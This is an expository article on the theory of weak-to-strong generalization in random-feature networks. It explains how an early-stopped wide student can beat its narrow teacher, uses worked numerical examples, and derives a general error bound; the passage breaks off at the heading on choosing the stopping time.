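# Weak-to-strong gains in random-feature networks trained with early stopping: the proofs and their limits

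## The setup: a narrow network labels data for a wide one

In weak-to-strong generalization, one machine learning model, the student, learns a task only from the predictions of a weaker model, the teacher, yet ends up with smaller errors than the teacher. This seems odd because training pulls the student towards the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. Theorists have asked whether a student can beat its teacher merely by being wider, that is, by having more hidden units. A proof now shows that it can for one simple class of neural networks, provided training stops at the right time. A second proof puts an upper limit on the gain.

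The question goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further on a particular task) on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. Across 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when fine-tuned on true labels. On a harder task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, it usually closed closer to a tenth of the gap.

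Burns and colleagues wrote of their result that "it is not obvious why this should happen at all". They noted that with infinite training data, a model trained simply to fit the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and gain nothing. Their intuition was that GPT-4 already had good internal representations of these tasks from its earlier training, so the weak labels only had to bring out an existing ability. They also called for an explanation of when and why the effect occurs, since good benchmark scores alone would not justify relying on it where the stakes are high.

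GPT-4 is hard to use for such an account because it differs from its teacher in several ways at once. It is larger, it has seen more text in pretraining, and some of that text probably contained questions much like the test questions. It was also fine-tuned on a limited number of examples for only a few passes. Any of these could explain the gain. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied a teacher and student that differ only in size. Neither network is pretrained, and both have the same kind of random hidden units, but the student has more of them. They conclude that the gain can arise in this setting "simply due to the size advantage of the student".

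### Random-feature networks

The network in question has two layers and computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢ σ(⟨uᵢ, x⟩), with the sum running over the hidden units i.

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit has its own weight vector uᵢ, takes the inner product ⟨uᵢ, x⟩ and passes it through a fixed function σ, the activation. The network then multiplies each unit's result by its output weight wᵢ and adds them up. In an ordinary neural network, training changes both the uᵢ and the wᵢ. In a random-feature network, the uᵢ are drawn at random and stay fixed, so training changes only the wᵢ.

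This makes the network far easier to analyse. The output is linear in the trainable weights, so fitting them under squared error is linear regression on the random functions. A network of m units can produce exactly the weighted sums of its m random functions, and adding units enlarges that set.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, adopted the same setup because strength has one clear meaning in it, width, and because the teacher's error and the course of the student's training can be written down explicitly. They add that random-feature models show some of the phenomena of deep networks and often serve as a substitute for them in theory. However, a random-feature network cannot develop new internal features during training, and Burns and colleagues' intuition about GPT-4 was about good features. The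 model can therefore show that width is sufficient for a gain, but not that width was the cause in GPT-4.

### The two stages

Write f* for the true function that the networks are supposed to learn, the target. Training then has two stages.

The teacher has m random hidden units. Its output weights minimise the squared difference between its output and f*, averaged over the whole input distribution rather than over a sample. The teacher is therefore the projection of f* onto the set of functions that its hidden units can produce.

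The student has many more hidden units than the teacher. Its output weights start at zero, so it predicts zero everywhere at first. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then trains these weights to reduce the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's. This second stage does not use the target f*. Training runs until the stopping time T, and the function the student computes then is the final one.

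A tiny example shows where a student might have something to gain. Take two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 1/4, and let the target be f* = x₁. Give the teacher one hidden unit with no nonlinearity, and suppose its random weights come out as (1, 1), so that the unit computes x₁ + x₂. All the teacher can do is scale this sum. The best scale turns out to be 0.8, which gives the prediction 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ and a mean squared error of

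0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 1/4 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

The teacher cannot include x₁ without also including x₂. The x₂ term accounts for four fifths of its error, because the target does not depend on x₂. A student that kept the 0.8x₁ and dropped the x₂ term would have an error of only 0.04. Nothing in the labels identifies the x₂ term as a mistake, so a theory has to explain how training could remove it.

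### What the idealisations take away

Real training has several sources of error that this setup leaves out, and each omission does a particular job.

Population training, meaning training on the whole input distribution as if data were unlimited, removes the error that comes from a finite sample. It also makes label noise irrelevant. Adding independent random noise to the true labels would raise the teacher's average squared error by the same constant for every choice of weights, so the best weights would not change. The teacher's only remaining defect is its narrow width. For the student, population training means having the teacher's prediction at every possible input.

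The analysis takes the student's width to infinity. Two students of finite width with different random draws of hidden units would train slightly differently, but these differences average out as the width grows. In the limit, the student at time T depends only on the teacher's predictions, the input distribution and T. The network must be rescaled for this limit to make sense. Medvedev and colleagues divide the speed of training by the number of student units, while Oliveira and Paquette divide the network's output by the square root of that number. Oliveira and Paquette expect their results to carry over to finite students wide enough to learn the target, but they leave the question of how wide to future work. Gradient flow removes any effect of the step size.

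In one respect, these choices make the problem harder for the student, because neither limited data nor limited width can stop it from copying its teacher. An infinitely wide student with unlimited teacher-labelled data can reproduce its teacher perfectly, and it does so if training runs forever, as Burns and colleagues argued. Any gain therefore has to come from stopping early. The conclusion that a fully trained student gains nothing applies to this idealised model, not to wide networks in general. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restore finite data, label noise and finite width and find gains without early stopping.

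### Measuring the gain

The two quantities to compare are the errors of the teacher and the student on the true target:

L_TE = average of (f_teacher(x) − f*(x))²,

L_ST = average of (f_student(x) − f*(x))².

The target is scaled so that the average of f*(x)² equals 1. A network that always predicts zero therefore has an error of exactly 1, and an error of 0.20, as in the example above, means that the network fails to capture a fifth of the target's variation. The weak-to-strong gain is the amount by which L_ST falls below L_TE.

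Burns and colleagues used a different yardstick, the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It compares the student with a ceiling, the performance that the same strong model reaches when it trains on true labels. In terms of errors, with L_ceiling for the error at the ceiling,

PGR = (L_TE − L_ST) / (L_TE − L_ceiling).

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that training on the teacher's labels was as good as training on the truth. The ceiling is often awkward to calculate, but there is a way round it. An error cannot be negative, so the denominator is at most L_TE. Replacing it by L_TE can only make the fraction smaller, as long as the student is at least as good as the teacher. Hence

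PGR ≥ (L_TE − L_ST) / L_TE = 1 − L_ST/L_TE.

Suppose the teacher's error is 0.20, the student's is 0.08 and the ceiling is 0.05. The true PGR is 0.12/0.15 = 0.8, while the bound is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. If the student is infinitely wide and can represent the target, the ceiling is zero and the bound equals the true PGR.

Medvedev and colleagues use this bound to show that the PGR can approach 1, but they consider that too coarse a description of the gain. As the teacher's error L_TE shrinks, the PGR goes to 1 whenever the ratio L_ST/L_TE goes to zero, however slowly, so very different students get nearly the same score. The figures below compare two hypothetical students, one whose error is the teacher's error to the power 1.5 and one whose error is the teacher's error squared.

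| Teacher's error L_TE | Error of student A (L_TE to the power 1.5) | PGR bound for A | Error of student B (L_TE squared) | PGR bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00000001 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, student B's error is a hundred times smaller than student A's, but their PGR bounds differ by less than 0.01. A more informative measure is the exponent, meaning the power of L_TE to which L_ST is comparable. The proofs about the size of the gain are stated in terms of such exponents.

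### Two kinds of unit

Medvedev and colleagues analyze two versions of the setup. In the first, the units are linear, σ(z) = z, the hidden weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the input coordinates are uncorrelated with unequal variances ψ₁ ≥ ψ₂ ≥ … ≥ ψ_d. Such a network can compute only linear functions of x, and its width determines which ones. A teacher with fewer than d units, such as the one-unit teacher above, can compute only those in a random subspace, whereas a student with at least d units can compute them all.

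The second version uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs and the hidden weight vectors are distributed uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. These networks compute nonlinear functions and are closer to what practitioners use.

To follow the student's training in either version one needs its kernel. This is a function of two inputs,

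K(x, x′) = average over u of σ(⟨u, x⟩) σ(⟨u, x′⟩),

and it measures how far the two inputs activate the same hidden units. For linear units it is just the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩. For ReLU units on the sphere it equals 1/(2d) when the two inputs coincide and 0 when they lie at opposite poles, because no unit is active at both. The kernel matters for training because of spillover: when gradient flow corrects an error at x′, the prediction at x moves too, in proportion to K(x, x′). At infinite width the kernel is all that matters about the hidden layer. Two networks with different hidden layers but the same kernel train in the same way.

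Each correction spills over into the student's other predictions, but the kernel's eigendirections let us separate these effects. An eigendirection is a function e(x) such that, if the student's remaining error has the shape of e, the spillover from all the corrections adds up to a change of the same shape. The error then shrinks without changing shape, at a rate given by the eigenvalue λ. In symbols, the average of K(x, x′)e(x′) over x′ equals λe(x). The eigendirections are mutually uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, so we can split any function the student can learn into its eigendirections, follow each part separately and add up the squared errors at the end.

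For linear units, the eigendirections are the input coordinates rescaled to xᵢ/√ψᵢ, and each eigenvalue is ψᵢ, the variance of xᵢ. In the two-input example, the eigendirections are x₁ and 2x₂, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/4. The student therefore learns the x₁ part of its labels four times as fast as the x₂ part. In this basis the teacher has coefficients 0.8 and 0.4 and the target has 1 and 0, so the teacher's error is again 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20.

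For ReLU units on the sphere, the eigendirections are spherical harmonics. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the harmonics are the waves cos kθ and sin kθ, where the degree k is the number of times the wave repeats around the circle. In higher dimensions, the harmonic of degree 0 is a constant, those of degree 1 are the coordinates, such as x₁, and those of degree 2 include x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² (all up to scale). Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly over the sphere.

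All harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue, which drops steeply from one degree to the next. Oliveira and Paquette give its order of magnitude as d to the power −(k + 1) for a fixed degree k with a nonzero eigenvalue. With d = 10, the eigenvalue is 1/400 for degree 1 and about 1/7,200 for degree 2, so the student learns linear functions about eighteen times faster than quadratic ones. The number of harmonics of each degree grows about as fast as the eigenvalue falls, roughly like d to the power k. In ten dimensions there are 10 of degree 1, 54 of degree 2 and 660 of degree 4.

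Odd degrees from 3 upwards have eigenvalue zero. A ReLU is the sum of a linear function (half its input) and an even function (half the absolute value of its input), so no sum of ReLUs can contain a harmonic of odd degree 3 or higher. The theorems for ReLU networks therefore concern targets made of a linear part and an even polynomial.

| | Linear units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | uncorrelated coordinates with variances ψᵢ | uniform on the unit sphere |
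| Hidden weights | independent standard Gaussian | uniform on the unit sphere |
| Eigendirections | xᵢ/√ψᵢ | spherical harmonics of degree 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, … |
| Eigenvalues λ | ψᵢ | one value per degree, falling steeply with the degree |

The narrow teacher has the same limitation in both versions. A single random ReLU unit mixes harmonics of every admissible degree, just as the unit x₁ + x₂ mixed two coordinates. A teacher with few such units therefore cannot fit a linear target without also introducing some quadratic and higher-degree terms. These unwanted terms lie in the directions with small eigenvalues, which the student learns slowly.

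## The student's exact solution and what the stopping time does

The student's training has an exact solution that takes only a few lines to derive. Gradient flow corrects the student's disagreement with the teacher at every input x′ at once, and each correction spills over to x in proportion to K(x, x′). The student's function at time t, written f_t, therefore follows

d f_t(x)/dt = average over x′ of K(x, x′) (f_teacher(x′) − f_t(x′)).

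(Differentiating a square also produces a factor of 2, but this only changes the unit of time.)

Medvedev and colleagues solve this equation one eigendirection at a time. Let λ be the eigenvalue of a direction, a the teacher's coefficient there and b(t) the student's. Averaging against the kernel multiplies an eigendirection by λ, so the equation becomes

db/dt = λ(a − b), with b = 0 at the start.

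The student closes its distance from the teacher at a rate proportional to the distance that remains. The distance therefore decays exponentially, a − b(t) = a e^(−λt), which gives

b(t) = (1 − e^(−λt)) a.

At time t the student has learned the fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the teacher's coefficient. This is 1% at t = 0.01/λ, 63% at t = 1/λ, 95% at t = 3/λ and 99.9% at t = 7/λ. The student's coefficient moves steadily from zero toward the teacher's and never overshoots it. Each direction is learned independently of the others.

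Adding up the directions gives the student's error on the true target. If c is the target's coefficient in a direction, then

L_ST(t) = sum over directions of ((1 − e^(−λt)) a − c)².

In directions where c is zero, the teacher's entire coefficient is error, so the student does better by learning less of it. In directions where c is larger than a, the student does best by learning the teacher's coefficient in full. The same stopping time T applies to both kinds of direction, so the outcome depends on which directions contain the teacher's error.

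### Where the teacher's error sits

An example with linear units shows the pattern. The target lies along a single eigendirection with eigenvalue 1, the signal direction. Another 111,000 directions have eigenvalue 0.001, and these are noise directions because the target has no component in them. The teacher has m = 1000 hidden units.

Each of the teacher's units has a random coefficient g in the signal direction, with mean square 1. Its coefficient in each of the 111,000 noise directions has a mean square of only 0.001, but these add up to 111. A typical unit therefore has about 111 times as much noise as signal, measured by mean square.

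The teacher can still do well by combining its units. Suppose it gives each unit an output weight of c₀g, for some constant c₀. The signal contributions then all have the same sign and add up to about 1000c₀. The noise parts of different units are nearly uncorrelated, because 1000 random vectors in 111,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so their squares add up to only about 111,000c₀². The teacher's error is roughly

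(1 − 1000c₀)² + 111,000c₀²,

which is smallest at c₀ = 1/1111. The teacher then has a coefficient of 1000/1111, or 0.90, in the signal direction, where the target has 1. Its error has two parts:

L_TE = 0.1² + 111,000/1111² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

The 0.01 is lost signal, and the 0.09 is the spurious part that the teacher added in directions where the target is zero. The spurious part is nine tenths of the error, but it is spread over so many directions that the typical coefficient in a noise direction is only about 0.0009.

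The teacher's error splits into 0.01 of lost signal and 0.09 of spurious prediction because the teacher is a least-squares fit, which leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the prediction. If the target lies in one direction and the teacher captures a fraction a of it, the spurious part must therefore equal a(1 − a). The lost signal is (1 − a)², so the total error is 1 − a. The one-unit teacher of the previous section had a = 0.8, so its error of 0.20 split into 0.04 and 0.16.

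A good teacher's error is therefore nearly all spurious, while a poor teacher's is mostly lost signal. At a = 0.5 the two parts are equal, so a student that removed all the spurious error would only halve the total. At a = 0.99 it would cut the total to a hundredth.

In ReLU networks, the harmonics of higher degree than any in the target serve as the noise directions. Medvedev and colleagues point out that the hard step in a proof is showing that a large share of the teacher's error lies in those directions. This is easy to check in the example because it has only one signal direction.

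### The error over time

Putting the example's numbers into the formula gives

L_ST(t) = (0.1 + 0.9e^(−t))² + 0.09(1 − e^(−0.001t))².

| Time t | Error in the signal direction | Error in the noise directions | Student's error L_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.1858 | 0.0000 | 0.1858 |
| 3 | 0.0210 | 0.0000 | 0.0210 |
| 7 | 0.0102 | 0.0000 | 0.0102 |
| 11.4 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.0100 |
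| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.0108 |
| 1000 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| 5000 | 0.0100 | 0.0888 | 0.0988 |
| no stopping | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

The student initially predicts zero everywhere, so its error starts much higher than the teacher's. It falls below the teacher's at about t = 1.4. By t = 7 the student has learned 99.9% of the teacher's signal but only 0.7% of each spurious coefficient, which amounts to about 0.005% of the spurious error because error scales with the square of the coefficients. The student's error is lowest near t = 11.4, where it is a tenth of the teacher's.

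The stopping time doesn't have to be exact, because the student's error stays below 0.011 from about t = 5.3 to t = 110, a twentyfold range. The error then rises, mostly between t = 100 and t = 5000, as the student learns the teacher's coefficients in the noise directions.

If training runs too long, the student's error rises back towards the teacher's 0.10. Once the student has learned the signal, its error approaches 0.10 from below, because at every finite time its spurious part is slightly smaller than the teacher's. In the limit, every fraction 1 − e^(−λt) equals 1, so all the student's coefficients match the teacher's and the gain disappears. In the idealised model, this happens for any target and any eigenvalues.

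The argument assumes that the student can reproduce the teacher's function and has the teacher's label for every input. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a study of convolutional networks, also attributes the need for early stopping to training on the full population of inputs, and finds that a student trained on a finite sample can outperform its teacher without stopping early.

The column for the signal direction never falls below 0.01 because the student's coefficient there rises towards the teacher's 0.90 rather than the target's 1. No stopping time can bring the student's error in this direction below the teacher's error of 0.10, and by the rule above, the lost signal is the square of that error, 0.10² = 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette write that the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". A general theorem sets a limit of the same order for other targets.

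### The need for a gap between eigenvalues

At a given stopping time, how much the filter shrinks a coefficient depends only on the eigenvalue of its direction, not on the coefficient's size or whether it is correct. Early stopping removes the teacher's mistakes in the example because the student learns the signal direction a thousand times faster than the noise directions. A good stopping time is several times longer than 1/λ for the slowest direction that matters to the target, and much shorter than 1/λ for the directions that hold most of the error. In the example, that means well above 1 and well below 1000.

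The table below shows what happens as the gap closes. The number of noise directions changes along with their eigenvalue, to keep the teacher's signal coefficient at 0.90 and its error at 0.10.

| Eigenvalue of the noise directions | Best stopping time | Student's lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.4 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.023 |
| 1 | never stop | 0.100 |

A hundredfold gap is nearly as good as a thousandfold one. With a tenfold gap, training must stop sooner, before the student has fully learned the signal, and by then it has already fit some of the spurious part. Its error is still less than a quarter of the teacher's.

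Early stopping does not help if the student learns the signal and noise directions at the same speed. The student at time t is then a scaled-down copy of the teacher, and scaling the teacher down makes it worse because the teacher minimised its error over all output weights, including their overall scale. If the student learned the noise directions faster than the signal, it would learn the teacher's mistakes first and never do better than the teacher.

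The two-input example of the previous section has a gap of only 4. The student's best error is about 0.102, near t = 3, compared with the teacher's 0.20. Early stopping therefore removes part of the unwanted x₂ term, but the student's error cannot get close to the 0.04 from lost signal because the student learns x₂ too soon.

In ReLU networks, the eigenvalue gap lies between one degree and the next. In ten dimensions, the eigenvalues for degrees 1 and 2 are 1/400 and about 1/7,200. If the target is linear and the student stops at t = 2000, it has learned 99% of the teacher's linear part and 24% of its quadratic part, so it keeps only about 6% of the teacher's squared error in the quadratic directions, and less in the higher degrees. The gap widens in higher dimensions. However, the student learns the constant function even faster than the linear ones, so it copies almost all of any error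 in the teacher's constant term.

### Early stopping as regularisation

People stopped gradient descent early to get better predictors long before anyone studied weak-to-strong generalization. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace the idea to 1974 in applied mathematics and 1989 in neural networks. Statisticians class it as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training labels too closely. The older work uses the same mathematics for the filter, but the errors in its labels have a different cause.

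In the older problem, the learner has a finite sample, and each label is the true value plus random noise. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) compares two gradient descent paths that start at zero. The first is the path gradient descent would take if it could train on the whole population. It leads to the regression function, which is the average label at each input and so the true value. The second is the path it takes on the actual sample, which usually leads to a function that fits the noise. The paths drift apart as training goes on, so the learner should stop while they are still close.

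Yao and colleagues quantify this trade-off for n examples and a constant step size. They bound the distance between the paths after t steps by a multiple of t/√n, and the distance from the population path to the truth by a multiple of t^(−r), where r is larger the more the target is concentrated in directions with large eigenvalues. Balancing the two bounds gives a stopping time of about n^(1/(2r+2)). If r = 1, this is the fourth root of n, which, ignoring constants, is about 10 steps for 10,000 examples and 100 steps for a hundred million. The learner should train longer when it has more data, and with unlimited data it need not stop.

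The wide student must stop training early even though it has unlimited data. Its labels come from the teacher, so the average label at each input is the teacher's prediction. The population path, which is safe in the theory of Yao and colleagues, therefore leads the student to the teacher's function with all its mistakes.

The formulas show the same contrast. Ali and colleagues' solution has the filter 1 − e^(−λt) for ordinary noisy labels. If the noise has variance σ², then the average squared error at the training inputs in a direction where the truth is zero comes to

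(σ²/n)(1 − e^(−λt))².

For the student, the corresponding error is a²(1 − e^(−λt))². It depends on time in the same way, starting at zero and growing as training continues. But σ²/n goes to zero as the sample grows, while a² is a property of the teacher and doesn't change with the number of labels the teacher provides. Only a better teacher, usually a wider one, would reduce a².

If the teacher's spurious part in the worked example were replaced by random noise with the same mean square, 0.09, drawn independently for every label, the labels would be just as inaccurate. But with unlimited data the noise would average out at every input, and a student trained to convergence would end up with 0.90 of the signal and an error of 0.01, with no need for early stopping. The actual teacher makes the same mistake each time it labels a given input, so its mistakes never average out, and training treats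 them as part of the function to be learned.

Chance enters the setup at one point, when the teacher's hidden units take their random values. Oliveira and Paquette use this to recover the older trade-off. They average over all possible teachers and split the student's error into a squared bias (the error of the average student) and a variance (the spread of students around that average). During training, the bias falls and the variance rises. In the worked example, the two terms almost exactly equal the errors in the signal direction and the noise directions, respectively. But any actual student has only one teacher, and more labels from that teacher don't reduce the variance.

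Ridge regression, the standard alternative to early stopping, would also work as a filter. It trains to convergence but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a penalty of strength p, the student would learn the fraction λ/(λ + p) of each coefficient. This also favours the fast directions, though less sharply than early stopping does. In the worked example, the best penalty is about 0.009 and reduces the student's error to 0.0126, compared with 0.0100 for early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) also studies a gain from ridge regression, but its analysis does not directly cover early stopping.

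For ordinary regression with noisy labels, Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow stopped at time t has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression with penalty 1/t, where error means the squared distance from the true coefficients. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, and that on some problems ridge regression is far worse even with the best penalty. In the setting of *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), early stopping matches the best ridge penalty only in degenerate cases. This is compatible with the other results, because a method can fall short of the best achievable error and still be within a constant factor of it. None of these results is about labels from a teacher, but they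 make it unsurprising that both filters work for the student.

In the older problem of training on noisy labels, a trainer can hold out some labels and stop when the error on them begins to rise. This does not work with the teacher's labels, because the student's disagreement with the teacher falls for as long as training lasts. The exact solution gives the mean squared disagreement as the sum of a²e^(−2λt) over all directions. In the worked example, it falls from 0.088 at the best stopping time to 0.000004 at t = 5000, while the error on the true target rises from 0.010 to 0.099. Choosing the stopping time T therefore requires either some true labels or advance knowledge of which eigendirections contain the target.

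## A general bound on the early-stopped student's error

The exact solution gives the student's error if we know the teacher's coefficient in every eigendirection. Outside simple examples, those coefficients are hard to find because they depend on all the teacher's hidden units. Medvedev and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound on the student's error that needs only the size of the teacher's error and a number κ_S that sets a minimum on how much of that error lies in directions the student learns slowly.

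### The statement

We number the eigendirections from fastest to slowest, so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, and assume that the target is a combination of the first K, all with positive eigenvalues. Any S ≥ K divides the directions into three groups: the target directions (1 to K), the middle directions (K + 1 to S, or none if S = K) and the slow directions (after S). We call the target and middle directions together the fast directions.

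For every stopping time T and every such S, the theorem gives

L_ST ≤ (1 − (1 − λ²_{S+1}T²) κ_S) L_TE + ‖f*‖² e^(−λ_K T)/(2 − e^(−λ_K T)).

Here ‖f*‖² is the average of f*(x)², which the scaling of the target sets to 1. Multiplying out the bracket makes the formula easier to read:

L_ST ≤ (1 − κ_S) L_TE + κ_S (λ_{S+1}T)² L_TE + e^(−λ_K T)/(2 − e^(−λ_K T)).

The term (1 − κ_S) L_TE is the part of the teacher's error that the theorem does not guarantee the student will remove. The term with (λ_{S+1}T)² covers the slowly learned mistakes that the student has begun to copy by time T, and it grows with T. The exponential term covers the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks as T increases.

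Besides the assumption about the target, the theorem has two conditions, both on the teacher. Its output weights must be the best possible for its hidden units, as in the set-up, and those units must have full rank on the fast directions. Full rank means that any function made from the fast directions is the fast part of some weighted sum of the units, which may also have a slow part.

The bound is deterministic. The teacher's units can be random, hand-designed or learned, and they need not resemble the student's, because the bound depends on the student only through its kernel. Randomness matters only when estimating κ_S for a teacher with random units.

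### Splitting the student's error

The proof first bounds the student's error in each group of directions. As before, a is the teacher's coefficient in a direction, c is the target's, and the student at time T has learned the fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of a.

The target directions need the most care. Write η = e^(−λT) for the fraction the student has not learned. Its error in the direction is

(1 − η)a − c = (1 − η)(a − c) − ηc,

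which combines a shrunken copy of the teacher's error with a missing piece of the target. To separate the two after squaring, use the inequality (x + y)² ≤ (1 + s)x² + (1 + 1/s)y², which holds for any positive s. Choosing s so that (1 + s)(1 − η)² = 1 gives

((1 − η)a − c)² ≤ (a − c)² + c² η/(2 − η).

The student's squared error is therefore at most the teacher's plus a penalty for stopping early. For small η the penalty is about ηc²/2, much larger than the η²c² one might expect from leaving a fraction η unlearned, because the student's shortfall adds to the teacher's before squaring. In the worked example, the squared error in the signal direction is (0.1 + 0.9η)², or 0.01 + 0.18η + 0.81η², and for small η most of the increase comes from the 0.18η term. The worst case is a teacher with about half the target's coefficient, for which the bound holds with equality.

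Among the target directions, η is largest for the slowest one, so replacing λ with λ_K and summing over these directions gives the exponential term of the theorem. The first K directions can include some where the target's coefficient is zero. For those, the bound includes the teacher's full error, with no reduction for the student.

In the middle directions, the target's coefficient is zero and the student's is at most the teacher's, so the student's squared error in those directions is also at most the teacher's.

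The target is also zero in the slow directions, but the student has learned very little there. Since 1 − e^(−x) is never more than x, the student's coefficient is at most λT|a| in size. Every slow direction has an eigenvalue of at most λ_{S+1}, so the student's squared error in these directions is at most (λ_{S+1}T)² times the teacher's.

| Directions | Target's coefficient | Student's squared error is at most |
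|---|---|---|
| target, 1 to K | any | the teacher's, plus the penalty for stopping early |
| middle, K + 1 to S | zero | the teacher's |
| slow, after S | zero | (λ_{S+1}T)² times the teacher's |

Let q be the share of the teacher's squared error that lies in the slow directions. Adding up the three rows gives

L_ST ≤ (1 − q) L_TE + q (λ_{S+1}T)² L_TE + the penalty.

This has the form of the theorem, with q in place of κ_S. As long as λ_{S+1}T is below 1, a larger q makes the right-hand side smaller, so the proof now needs only a lower bound on q.

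### Why the teacher's mistakes must reach the slow directions

A badly trained teacher could make all its mistakes in the target directions. Suppose a teacher outputs 0.9 times the target and nothing in other directions. Its error is 0.01, and none of it is in the directions the student learns slowly, so the student has nothing to filter out by stopping early. But this teacher is not optimal, because scaling up its output weights would remove the error. Optimality rules out such cases in general, and the proof quantifies how strongly.

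The proof uses two projections. The first projects the target f* onto the functions that the teacher's units can produce, which gives the optimal teacher. The second keeps only the fast part of a function by dropping the slow directions. Let r = f_teacher − f* be the teacher's error. Because the teacher is the projection of the target, r is uncorrelated with every function the teacher's units can produce. The target has no slow part, so the slow part of r is the slow part of the teacher's prediction.

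By the full-rank condition, some weighted sum g of the teacher's units has the same fast part as r. It will usually have a slow part too. Let τ_S be a number such that, for any required fast part, the units can supply it with a slow part at most τ_S times as large in mean square. Since r and g are uncorrelated, the average of r·g is zero. That average splits into a fast contribution and a slow one. The fast contribution is the mean square of r's fast part, so the slow contribution must cancel it:

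mean square of r_fast = −(average of r_slow · g_slow).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the size of r_slow times the size of g_slow, where size means the root mean square. The size of g_slow is at most √τ_S times the size of r_fast. Dividing both sides by the size of r_fast and squaring leaves

mean square of r_fast ≤ τ_S × mean square of r_slow.

The teacher's total error L_TE is the sum of these two mean squares, so it is at most (1 + τ_S) times the slow one. Hence

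q ≥ 1/(1 + τ_S) = κ_S.

A more direct argument also shows why an optimal teacher's r must have a slow part. If r had none, the teacher could subtract a small multiple of g from its prediction. The fast error would fall in proportion to that multiple, while the new slow error would grow only with its square. A small enough correction would reduce the total error, so an optimal teacher would already have made it.

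Substituting κ_S for q completes the proof when λ_{S+1}T is below 1. The theorem still holds for longer training, because the student's squared error in a slow direction never exceeds the teacher's. However, the bound is then larger than L_TE and therefore not useful.

Medvedev and colleagues require full rank only on the first K directions. This is enough when S = K, but the argument for a larger S needs full rank on all S directions. For example, suppose the teacher has one unit whose coefficients in three eigendirections are 1, 1 and 1, and the target is the first eigendirection alone, so K = 1. The teacher predicts a third of the unit's output, and its error is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. With S = 2, the formula for κ_S gives 2/3, but the third direction, which is the slow one, contains only a sixth of the error. A student that had learned the first two directions and not the third would have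 an error of 5/9, while the formula would give about 2/9. Random linear or ReLU units satisfy the full-rank condition on all S directions with probability 1, provided the teacher has at least S of them.

### What κ_S measures

The teacher can produce output in the fast directions only by combining its units, and each unit also has slow components. The contamination ratio τ_S bounds how large the slow part of the output can be relative to the fast part, in mean square and in the worst case. If τ_S is 0.25, then κ_S is 0.8, and at least four fifths of the teacher's error is slow.

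Two m × m matrices turn this into a formula. Let A_ij be the sum, over the fast directions, of the product of unit i's and unit j's coefficients, and let B_ij be the same sum over the slow directions. If the teacher's output weights form the vector w, the mean square of its fast part is wᵀAw and that of its slow part is wᵀBw. Then

κ_S = 1/(1 + τ_S), where τ_S is the largest eigenvalue of (√A)⁺ B (√A)⁺.

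The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that do not have one. When a teacher has more than S units, many weight vectors produce the same fast part, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest norm. That vector does not always produce the smallest slow part, so κ_S can understate the true share q.

In the two-input example from the set-up, the single unit has coefficient 1 in the fast direction and 1/2 in the slow one, so A = 1, B = 1/4 and κ_S = 0.8. This matches the slow share of the teacher's actual error, 0.16/0.20. In the larger example, the weights that build one unit of signal add a slow part of about 111/1000 in mean square, so κ_S = 1/1.111, or 0.90, which also matches the true share.

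Medvedev and colleagues can confuse a reader here by describing κ_S as measuring the "alignment" of the teacher's features with the fast directions, then calling "this misalignment" crucial for the gain in the next sentence. A value near 1 helps the student because the teacher's units can then build fast functions with little contamination, so nearly all the remaining error is slow. Some contamination is still necessary, since a teacher with none would reproduce the target perfectly and leave nothing to gain.

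For the same reason, κ_S limits the teacher's error. The units can produce the target plus a slow part of at most τ_S, and scaling this down by the best factor gives an error of at most τ_S/(1 + τ_S), which equals 1 − κ_S. An optimal teacher does at least as well, so L_TE ≤ 1 − κ_S. The unavoidable term in the theorem, (1 − κ_S) L_TE, is therefore at least L_TE². This bound cannot establish more than a quadratic improvement for any choice of T.

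### Choosing the stopping time

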